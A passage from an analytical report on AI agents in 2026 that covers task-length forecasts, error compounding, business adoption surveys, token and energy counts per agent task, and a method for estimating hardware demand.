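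| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 50% | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 6.2 | Summer 2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 80% | About 12 minutes (from Naam) | 9.7 | Summer 2032 | Early 2030 |

Dates around 2030 fall well within this range. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that reliability on real work will improve as fast as test scores have. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests, agents would not be able to handle month-long tasks until about 2040. All of these dates are for when agents become capable of the work, and organisations adopt more slowly than capability grows.

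### Compounding errors

An agent that works unattended has to complete many steps without a mistake that ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error is fatal, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

An agent that can find and repair its own mistakes does much better. If it repairs half of them, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to 90%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps is then 37%, the same as its chance of completing 100 without repairs.

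This kind of repair works well in programming because a faulty program often produces an error message or fails a test. An agent that sends a tactless email to a client gets no such warning and can't take the email back. METR says very few of its tasks are "punishing" in this way, so its results probably overstate how well agents would do where mistakes have serious consequences. This also helps explain Claude Duet's approval step, which has a person check the agent's actions where it can't correct its own mistakes.

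Errors add up for agents that do many short jobs. An inbox agent that runs every five minutes and succeeds 99% of the time will fail about three times a day. At 99.9%, it will fail about twice a week, which many people would accept for sorting mail but not for paying bills.

The 99% calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, but METR's data suggest otherwise. If each minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal error, Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same assumption gives 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27. The models fail on short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would imply, probably because some tasks are too hard for them regardless of length.

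METR's breakdown for the older model GPT-5 supports this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, and on tasks the model always fails it just adds to the token bill. If an agent has a 50% chance of success per attempt and something can reliably recognise a correct result, three attempts raise the chance to 88%.

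These patterns weaken an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and has nothing to do with reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He is right that nobody would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time. But a company that can learn which tasks its agent always completes can automate those and keep the others for people. In that case, the 50% horizon understates how useful the agent is.

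METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons suggests, very roughly, that the model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. Reaching a full working day at that reliability would take almost seven more doublings. That would happen between summer 2028 and spring 2030 if the 99% horizon grows at the same rate as the others, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. However, this estimate covers only tidy software tasks.

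### Work that is hard to check

AI companies can train models by reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Progress there might not carry over to work that requires judgment. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work rather than only on whether it passed automatic tests.

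METR tested models' judgment directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work are less clear-cut, however. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did better at communication than at writing code, even though code is easier to check than a written message. The tasks may have differed in length and difficulty, so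 the percentages aren't strictly comparable. They are still encouraging for always-on agents, which spend much of their time monitoring things and telling people about them. But OpenAI's staff also found mistakes in apparently finished work, so someone still has to check it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one kind of judgment more carefully: deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out on a single Nvidia H100. The coding agent was the same in every run, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on the chip and 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and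 the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline.

The main measure compares how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours on the chip and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

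The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than their speed at reaching a good answer. Measured by final scores, regardless of the computing used, models have doubled their performance relative to the experts only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. For unattended work, quality may matter more than speed, because an agent that reaches the same mediocre result in half the time still needs someone to improve that result.

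METR found a similar limit when it compared the cost of progress by people and by agents. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% improvement. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5% on budgets of up to $10,000. Agents were better value than people only on budgets of $3,300 at most. Opus 5.5 is newer than both models, so its lower costs in TasteVal may partly reflect progress since METR's test.

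Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and the result calls for caution because they chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, where AI models do best. They also supplied the problems themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on.

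## How widely are agents used now, and what slows them?

A minority of businesses use AI agents in 2026, and most that use AI still rely mainly on chatbots. Yet on at least one large platform, agents use about five times as many tokens as people do, because a few heavy users account for much of the traffic. For everyone else, the main obstacles are running costs, the work of testing and supervising agents, and liability for their mistakes.

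### What businesses report

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by businesses. Every two weeks it questions about 200,000 businesses, one of six groups in a sample of 1.2 million. In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the increase came after early May, since *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (US Census Bureau, 2026) puts the share at 17–20% from December until then. The increase was larger than businesses had expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April they expected the share to reach about 22% by autumn.

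AI use is much more common among large businesses than small ones. Willison (2026) charted the results by business size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, use rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Among those with fewer than 50, it was between 21% and 24%. If the ratio of users to non-users keeps growing at the recent rate, half of the large businesses will be using AI by spring 2027, and half of all businesses by about the end of 2028.

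These figures are hard to compare over longer periods because the question has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of large businesses said yes in September 2025. It then asked about "any of its business functions", which probably explains most of the jump to 30% by February. The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when a presidential order made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Another weakness is that only about 10% of businesses answered when the Bureau added detailed AI questions last winter, although that still produced some 117,000 responses.

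The Bureau's main question also covers AI of every kind, so a shop that used a chatbot once to edit an advertisement counts the same as a bank with thousands of agents. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses using AI applied it in only one to three functions, most often sales and marketing.

Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they count differently. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. The full working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares that 18% with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work. Some of them may do so without telling their employer, so a manager filling in a Census form wouldn't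 know.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Few surveys ask about agents separately, but Goldman Sachs did so in August 2026, when it surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of those users relied on stand-alone chatbots and only 18% used agents. That makes agent users about 15% of the whole group. Owners who sign up for a business course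 are probably keener on new tools than most, so the share among all small businesses is likely lower. However, 54% of the AI users had AI features in software they already owned, such as the agents in the accounting program QuickBooks, and some may not have thought of these as agents.

IDC's finding that 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026 is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Enterprises are larger than the businesses in Goldman Sachs' survey, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is so wide that IDC must also define deployment much more loosely.

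### A few heavy users

OpenAI's data on its business customers show that use is uneven. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that the typical firm's AI output, measured in tokens, has roughly doubled since April 2025. Output among the top tenth of firms has grown more than 17-fold, and these firms now produce about eight times as much as the typical one. In the sector that includes technology companies, the gap is almost twelvefold. The heaviest users also rely much more on plug-ins and "skills" (reusable instructions for particular jobs), so their higher output doesn't come only from more chatting.

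These figures suggest that the top tenth of firms produce almost as many tokens as the other nine tenths together. If the rest reached the top tenth's current level, the total would rise almost fivefold without a single new company adopting AI. This calculation is rough because it treats all the other firms as typical and ignores differences in size. But it means the share of companies using AI, which most surveys measure, is a poor guide to hardware demand.

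Agents are also spreading beyond programmers. The number of legal workers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew 108-fold between February and August 2026, more than in any other profession. This growth is less impressive than it looks because the starting number must have been very small and OpenAI was making Codex more widely available at the same time.

### Google's and OpenRouter's token counts

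Google publishes the largest token count. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the monthly total across Google's products and services as 9.7 trillion in May 2024, 480 trillion in spring 2025, 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The count grew about 50-fold in the first year and just under sevenfold in the second. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it grew at a rate equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

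The latest figure, from October 2026, covers only Google's API, through which customers' own software sends requests to the company's models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than in the previous quarter. That is about four and a half times the 7 billion reported a year earlier in Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025).

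Google's totals don't separate agents from people, but OpenRouter's do. OpenRouter passes requests from apps to hundreds of models run by about 70 providers. Agents began using more tokens than people there in early February 2026. Matsuoka dates the crossover to about 1 February, while *Agent Token Usage Reaches 5.2x of Humans, but Real Bills Are ~2x* (2026) gives 6 February as the last day people used more. By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens, up 14-fold in six months, and people were using 1.4 trillion, up 2.8-fold.

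The August figures are almost certainly daily, although the article calls them weekly. OpenRouter was handling more than 31 trillion tokens a week in late May, so a weekly total of 8.7 trillion in August would mean its traffic had fallen by more than 70%. As a daily figure, 8.7 trillion comes to about 61 trillion a week, roughly double the level in May.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of all inference worldwide, co-founder Chris Clark estimated in SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch between models, and they are probably much more likely to build agents than the average user of ChatGPT or Gemini. The crossover shows how quickly agents can dominate traffic among such customers, but it may not have happened yet in the market as a whole.

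### Why token counts mislead

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, thinks that the published counts make demand look stronger than it is. Taken at face value, they show it growing four to seven times a year. He gives five reasons for doubting this:

- **Tokens pushed on users.** Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not anyone asked for them. The tokens reflect Google's product decisions more than anyone's willingness to pay.
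- **Switching between platforms.** When a developer who used to buy directly from OpenAI moves to OpenRouter, OpenRouter's count rises but the world's does not.
- **Subsidised prices.** Some companies sell tokens below cost, particularly in China's price war, and part of that demand would vanish at normal prices. Third-party estimates put China's use at 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, six times the level of mid-2025.
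- **Repeated re-reading.** An agent sends much of the same material back to the model at every step, including its instructions, files and earlier results. Matsuoka considers these the least valuable tokens, and the first that companies will cut.
- **Selective publication.** Companies publish token counts when the numbers are spectacular. Heavy use of agents also began only in early 2026, so the growth rates come from the steepest part of the curve.

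After allowing for these five biases, Matsuoka estimates that underlying growth is two- to threefold a year. That is close to the doubling that planned data centres need to pay for themselves in his model. He argues well for the five biases, but the estimate is mostly judgement because he doesn't quantify any of them or show how they combine.

The size of his correction is also questionable, because unwanted tokens inflate the growth rate only if their share of the total is growing. If a third of Google's tokens were unwanted last year and a third are unwanted now, both totals are too high, but the growth rate is correct. For a measured sixfold increase to reflect a real threefold one, the share of genuine demand would have to halve in a year, for example from 80% to 40%.

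Re-reading could have grown that fast. On OpenRouter, agents' share of all tokens rose from half to 84% in six months, and PPC Land reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens come from stored prompts that the model has already processed. Because these tokens are much cheaper, agents use 5.2 times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter but their bills are only about twice as high. Switching probably matters there too, since people's own use of the platform nearly tripled in half a year, and it seems unlikely that this came only from people chatting more.

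The evidence that Google's growth depends on pushed tokens, such as those in search summaries, is weaker. API customers choose to send their requests, so the API figures exclude these summaries, and they still grew 4.5-fold in a year. But they started from a small base, and in autumn 2025 the API handled about 300 trillion tokens a month, less than a quarter of Google's total if the company counts both the same way. The API figures may also include a lot of re-reading and some subsidised use, so underlying growth of threefold a year is quite possible, though only twofold is harder to reconcile with them.

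Matsuoka was even more cautious about the future. He argued that his two-to-three-times estimate should count as an upper limit until two more quarters of data were available, because in the second quarter of 2026 companies went from encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible to rationing them. Data since then show no slowdown in volume. OpenRouter's traffic roughly doubled between late May and August, and Google's API traffic rose 40% in a quarter, a rate that would almost quadruple it in a year.

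Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March, as Chinese open models went from a small fraction of its traffic to more than half. Providers' token counts also miss some demand because they leave out open models that companies run on their own machines. Matsuoka expects more companies to run models this way.

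### Limits on spending

Cost is slowing the use of agents. In a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders, reported by PPC Land, 49% had scaled back agent projects because they cost more to run than they were worth, and only 35% had a full view of what their AI systems cost. Matsuoka cites a June 2026 UBS survey in which about 60% of companies were restraining their AI spending, as well as press reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget within months and that Microsoft cancelled some internal licences. Small businesses still spend little on AI. In Goldman Sachs' survey, 73% of those using it paid nothing or less than $100 a month.

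A company that needs to save money can run fewer agents, but it can also trim the material each agent re-reads or send easy jobs to a cheaper model. Many seem to have switched to cheaper models. Matsuoka reports that models costing less than $1 per million tokens read went from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 to 41% in June. Moving a job from a $10 model to a $1 model lets the same budget cover ten times as many tokens. Tight budgets may therefore reduce revenue at the AI companies that charge the most well before they reduce the number of agents.

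### Testing and liability

A company also has to find out whether it can trust an agent with the job. A consultant writing in Observer in autumn 2026 described how it should do this. The people who understand the work collect real tasks and agree on what counts as an acceptable answer. The business decides how often the agent has to meet that standard and writes a risk assessment. A separate group checks the results before the agent goes live, and someone monitors it afterwards.

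Projects often stall at the independent check because the people qualified to judge the work already have full-time jobs. Among the consultant's clients, teams with agents in operation were often monitoring three to five of them by hand. Gartner forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have 150,000 agents in 2028. At five agents per team, monitoring them would take 30,000 teams, so companies can't get near that number unless software does most of the monitoring. The consultant advises companies on these problems and has some reason to stress them, but the account is consistent with Goldman Sachs' survey, in which 74% of small-business owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

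Companies have good legal reasons to be cautious about agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its website chatbot said, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. An agent that can pay invoices or change customer records exposes its owner to much larger claims than a chatbot that gives wrong information. According to Observer, Anthropic devotes about 80 of the 261 pages of its leaked stock-market prospectus to what can go wrong with its technology.

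Companies also have to keep testing after an agent goes live. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and a bank or hospital may need longer than that to test a replacement and get it approved. A company that switches to a cheaper model has to test again too.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that how quickly AI has its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. They accept that AI may be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but expect the change to take decades. On this view, companies will still have to redesign jobs, assign responsibility and learn what to delegate, even with better models.

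The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in early 2026, in an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Patel suspected that talk of slow adoption was an excuse for models that couldn't yet do the job, because companies hire people all the time and, he said, hiring a person is far more trouble than bringing in an AI. Amodei, whose company had been growing about tenfold a year, expected adoption to be very fast but not instant, since someone still has to sell the product and get it through each customer's purchasing process.

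Patel's comparison is weak for a company's first agent but much stronger for its thousandth. An employer can hire an accountant based on a qualification and references, and everyone knows who is responsible if the accountant makes a mistake. For its first agent, a company has to work out for itself how to judge competence and who is responsible for mistakes. Once it has tested and approved that agent, it can run a thousand copies on similar work the same day, whereas each new accountant has to be recruited and trained. This would help explain why OpenAI's heaviest users have pulled so far ahead of the typical firm.

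Adoption should speed up when better models arrive if weak models are the main obstacle, and rise more steadily if the main obstacle is how slowly organisations change. In the Census Bureau's survey, AI use has grown about twice as fast since May 2026 as in the previous six months, which slightly favours Patel's view that weak models are the main obstacle. The evidence is weak because the survey covers all AI, not just agents, and a business can start using a chatbot without reorganising anything.

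Demand for hardware depends heavily on which companies are slow to adopt agents. Even if most businesses take until the 2030s, the supply of tokens could run short if the few that have already done the testing keep multiplying the number of agents they run.

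## How much more computing does an agent use than a chatbot?

An agent may use no more computing than a chatbot for a quick lookup, but hundreds of times as much for a programming job. In one set of laboratory tests, simple agents needed about two to five times as much hardware per request as a chatbot. Coding agents use roughly 140 to 600 times the energy of a typical chat answer, according to estimates from 2026. Tests of two unusually thorough research agents are the source of a widely repeated claim that agents use 60–130 times as much energy as chatbots, which doesn't apply to agents in general.

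### Reading the same text again

Most of an agent's extra tokens come from processing the same text repeatedly. After each action, the agent's software adds the result to the context (the text the model works from) and sends the whole context back to the model for the next step.

The context is long even at the start. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded about 22,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user typed anything. A request to get familiar with a project then set off five to ten large calls to the model.

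Suppose an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 1,800, so the context grows by 2,000. The table shows the cumulative number of tokens the model reads, with and without caching, which stores the work already done on earlier text.

| Step | Tokens read at this step | Total read so far | New tokens so far | Cost so far with caching, in ordinary input tokens |
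|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 70,000 | 18,000 | 27,700 |
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 28,000 | 51,200 |

After ten steps, the model has read 190,000 tokens and written only 2,000. If the starting context is c tokens and grows by g tokens per step, the total read after n steps is

n × c + g × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 100-step job would read 10.9 million tokens, 57 times as many as the ten-step job.

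With caching, the provider keeps the key-value cache from one step to the next, so the model processes only the new text, which in the example is 28,000 of the 190,000 tokens. The chip still fetches the stored data for the other 162,000 from memory, but that takes much less work than processing them again. The last column uses the Anthropic prices that Couch lists, under which stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price and storing it initially costs 25% extra. Caching then cuts the cost of reading by 73% over ten steps and by 88% over 100.

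Caching matters far more for agents than for chatbots. Kim, Shin and colleagues found in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025) that caching let a server handle 5.6 times as many agent requests per second, but only 3% more chatbot requests.

The stored data takes up scarce memory while the agent waits for a tool or a person, and *TraceLab* (2026) found these waits hard to predict in coding sessions. If the provider deletes the data to make room, the model has to process the whole context again. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) recorded real coding sessions and found that standard serving software managed the stored data badly. Their system uses information about each tool call to predict which data the agent will need again. It reduced deletions by a factor of up to 2.6 and completed sessions up to 3.5 times as fast.

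### Reasoning, retrying and delegating

Models often write out long chains of reasoning before they act. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of AI energy use. It puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) and an answer with reasoning at 4.7 Wh, about 14 times as much. The reasoning figure is rough because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. Chatbots can reason too, so this part of the gap isn't specific to agents.

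Failed steps add more work. Ali and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 1% chance of failing at each of 50 steps does 65% more work than necessary if it starts over after each failure. At 2%, it does 2.7 times the necessary work. Their formula counts every failed attempt as a full run. If the agent restarts as soon as a step fails, the extra work at 1% is about 31%. If it saves its progress after every step, the extra work is about 1%.

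Agents can also waste tokens without failing outright. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, and they were no more accurate than in mid-priced runs. One model, Kimi-K2, used about 2 million more tokens on problems no model solved than on problems every model solved.

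An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, each with its own context. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) covers two coding agents in commercial use at a large cloud provider. Sub-agents made 25% of the model calls in one and 86.5% in the other. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared a plain model with set-ups of one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task. Energy use generally rose as the set-ups became more complex.

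### Anthropic's 4 and 15

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is the source of the most quoted token multiples. In the company's own data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and teams of agents used about 15 times as many as chats. The article describes Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent sends several sub-agents to search the web at the same time. Anthropic didn't publish the sample, define a chat, or say whether text read repeatedly is counted each time.

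Other publications have repeated these numbers without the limits. *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* (Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy, 2026), a Goldman Sachs publication for investors, attributes both multiples to "studies", although its footnote names only Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* divides one multiple by the other and reports that a team of agents uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, which is more precise than two rounded figures allow.

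Anthropic presented the multiples as a drawback, but the extra tokens improved the results. On the company's internal research test, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2%. Customers may therefore keep paying for teams to answer valuable questions, even if cheaper set-ups are available.

Energy use can rise almost as fast as token use. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a Microsoft study, estimates that a query with 15 times the usual number of tokens uses about 13 times the energy (4.32 Wh instead of 0.34 Wh). That estimate assumes extra computation to reach a better answer, so an agent whose extra tokens are mostly stored text would use less energy.

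### Where "60–130 times" comes from

Seevers and colleagues also describe "autonomous, always-on systems" as roughly 60–130 times as energy-intensive as chatbots. Their source is the paper by Kim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST. Each agent in that paper worked on a single request and then stopped, so none was always-on.

Kim and colleagues studied five designs, but the energy comparison covers only two:

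- **Reflexion** attempts a question, criticises its own attempt and tries again.
- **LATS** explores several possible lines of reasoning in parallel and continues with the most promising.

The agents Reflexion and LATS both answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. They ran on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. With the smaller model, Reflexion used 131 times as much energy as a single chatbot reply from the same model, and LATS used 72 times as much. With the larger model, the multiples were 137 and 62. Digital Trends described agents as "over hundred times worse" in the headline of *AI's energy tax was already concerning*, but that is true only of Reflexion.

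The multiples are so high mainly because Kim and colleagues chose the most accurate setting for each agent, regardless of how much computing it needed. At first, 8.7 extra seconds per question improved Reflexion's accuracy by 4%, but later the same improvement took another 269.5 seconds. A business would be unlikely to run an agent at the chosen setting, where Reflexion with the smaller model took nearly 11 minutes per question and answered 38% of the questions correctly.

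The same paper also tests a more ordinary agent called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using a tool. One A100 running the smaller model could answer 6.4 chatbot requests a second. With ReAct, it could handle 2.6 HotpotQA questions or 1.2 tasks in a simulated online shop a second. ReAct therefore needed 2.5 to 5.3 times as much hardware per request, which is close to Anthropic's multiple of 4. This test is also more realistic than the energy test, because the server handled many requests at once, as commercial services do, instead of one at a time.

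The energy figures, which reach 348 Wh per question for Reflexion with the larger model, are inflated because the tests handled one request at a time. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a later version of the Microsoft study, found that estimates based on such conditions overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The chatbot baseline is inflated too, so the agent-to-chatbot multiples are probably more reliable than the watt-hour figures.

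Goldman's range thus summarizes four measurements fairly, but it is a poor estimate for agents in general. It is far too high for an agent that looks up a few facts and may be too low for one that writes software.

### Coding agents in 2026

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a coding conversation with several rounds. Most of these tokens were stored text that the model read again.

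Two heavy users of Claude Code estimated its energy use from their own logs. Couch's median session used about 41 Wh, or 138 times as much as a typical chat query, over 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink, covers eight weeks of his use in summer 2026. The 1,138 instructions he typed led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that each instruction used 150 Wh (range 60 to 290), about 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt.

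Each of Hausfather's instructions used about 2.9 million tokens, compared with around a thousand for a simple chat exchange. That is 2,900 times the tokens but only 600 times the energy. The average token took about a fifth as much energy as one in a chat because 96% of the tokens were stored text and only 0.4% were newly written.

Bahi gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent, 440 times the energy of a short chat answer. The agent figure is Hausfather's estimate compared with a different chat figure, so it doesn't confirm that estimate. Bahi considers the agent figures the least certain in the database. AI companies don't disclose how much energy re-reading stored text takes, and Hausfather's range comes mostly from varying that amount between 1% and 25% of the energy for new text.

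Direct measurements are rarer. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) measured medians of 17 to 98 Wh per run for agents running on local machines, depending on the type of task. The agents in *AgentStop* (2026) used much less energy. They took three or four steps to answer a research question, and the larger of two small models used about 0.35 Wh on each question it got wrong, almost exactly Bahi's figure for a chat answer.

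| Agent and job | Compared with | Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, lookups and web shopping (Kim and colleagues) | Chatbot reply | Hardware per request | 2.5–5.3 |
| Single agents (Anthropic) | Chat | Tokens | 4 |
| Teams of agents (Anthropic) | Chat | Tokens | 15 |
| Reflexion and LATS, Wikipedia questions (Kim and colleagues) | Chatbot reply | Measured chip energy | 62–137 |
| Coding session (Couch) | Typical query | Estimated energy | 138 |
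| Instruction to a coding agent (The Climate Brink) | Median chat prompt | Estimated energy | 600 |
| Software problem (Bai and colleagues) | Coding chat | Tokens | 1,200 |

Much of the spread comes from the size of the job. Someone who fixed a bug with a chatbot would also need many messages, so comparing the whole job with one chat exchange exaggerates the extra computing an agent uses. A forecaster will get a better estimate by multiplying the number of jobs by the tokens each one needs than by applying a single multiple to chatbot use.

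Even then, the tokens per job are hard to predict. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the highest token count among runs on the same problem was typically twice the lowest, and sometimes 30 times the lowest. The time a person would need is only a rough guide. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

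Token counts can also understate how much hardware agents need. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) examined an hour of peak traffic at Microsoft and found that servers handling short requests could process 14 times as many at once as servers handling long ones. Each token that an agent writes after a long context may therefore tie up far more of a chip than a token in a short chat. Better scheduling can offset part of this difference. Microsoft roughly halved the number of GPUs it needed by sending short and long requests to separate servers. The cost per token also falls every year for both agents and chatbots, so the ratio between their costs should change less than the costs themselves.

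### Always-on does not mean always computing

Seevers and colleagues argue that Anthropic's multiples understate future demand because agents will run persistently, whereas people open a chatbot only occasionally. Frequency does matter, but total computing depends on both how often an agent becomes active and how much it does each time.

An agent that starts every ten minutes runs 144 times a day. At 10,000 tokens per run, it uses 1.44 million tokens a day. If it writes 500 of those tokens per run, at 50 tokens a second, the model spends 24 minutes a day writing. An agent that wrote at the same speed without pause would produce 4.32 million tokens a day, three times the first agent's total.

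The difference in cost is larger because tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. GPT-6 Astra charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, the first agent would cost about $17 a day without caching, and the second would cost $216 a day for its writing alone, or 12.5 times as much.

Agents also wait for tools to finish in the middle of a job. In Kim and colleagues' tests, tools accounted for 30% of the running time on average, and a GPU serving only one request was idle for up to 54.5% of the running time. A provider can use that idle time for other customers' work, but the tools still need CPUs.

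Caching may save less for an agent that wakes occasionally than for one that works continuously. Bai and colleagues based their cost calculations on Anthropic's price for caching text for five minutes. An agent that wakes every ten minutes would have to process the text again each time, or its operator would have to pay for longer storage.

The jobs that an always-on agent starts can easily use more tokens than its routine checks. One instruction like Hausfather's uses about 2.9 million tokens, twice as many as a full day of ten-minute checks. An inbox agent that started one such job a day would triple its token use, though most of the extra tokens would be stored text, which takes little computing to process. Its demand for hardware would depend much more on how many jobs it started than on how many hours it ran.

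## How is a forecast of agent use turned into chips, power and spending?

To estimate how many chips agents will need, a forecaster multiplies the number of users by tasks per user per year and tokens per task, then divides by the number of tokens a chip can process in a year. Several of these inputs are guesses, and one of them can change the answer tenfold. Most of the well-known forecasts for 2030 instead extend trends in chip shipments, power use or spending, and bring in agents afterwards to explain where the demand will come from.

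### From users to dollars

The full chain is

accelerators = users × tasks per user per year × tokens per task ÷ tokens per accelerator per year ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the share of installed computing capacity that is doing useful work. Dividing the number of accelerators needed by the number that one gigawatt can power gives the power requirement in gigawatts, and multiplying that by the cost per gigawatt gives the spending in dollars.

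Suppose 120 million office workers each give an agent eight jobs a day, 250 days a year, and each job takes 2.9 million tokens, the average for one instruction in Zeke Hausfather's coding logs. The agents would use about 700 quadrillion tokens a year.

| Term | Value in the example | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 million | Surveys measure current use; any figure for 2030 is a forecast |
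| Tasks per user | 2,000 a year | Mostly guesswork |
| Tokens per task | 2.9 million | Measured for some coding agents, but runs on the same problem can differ 30-fold |
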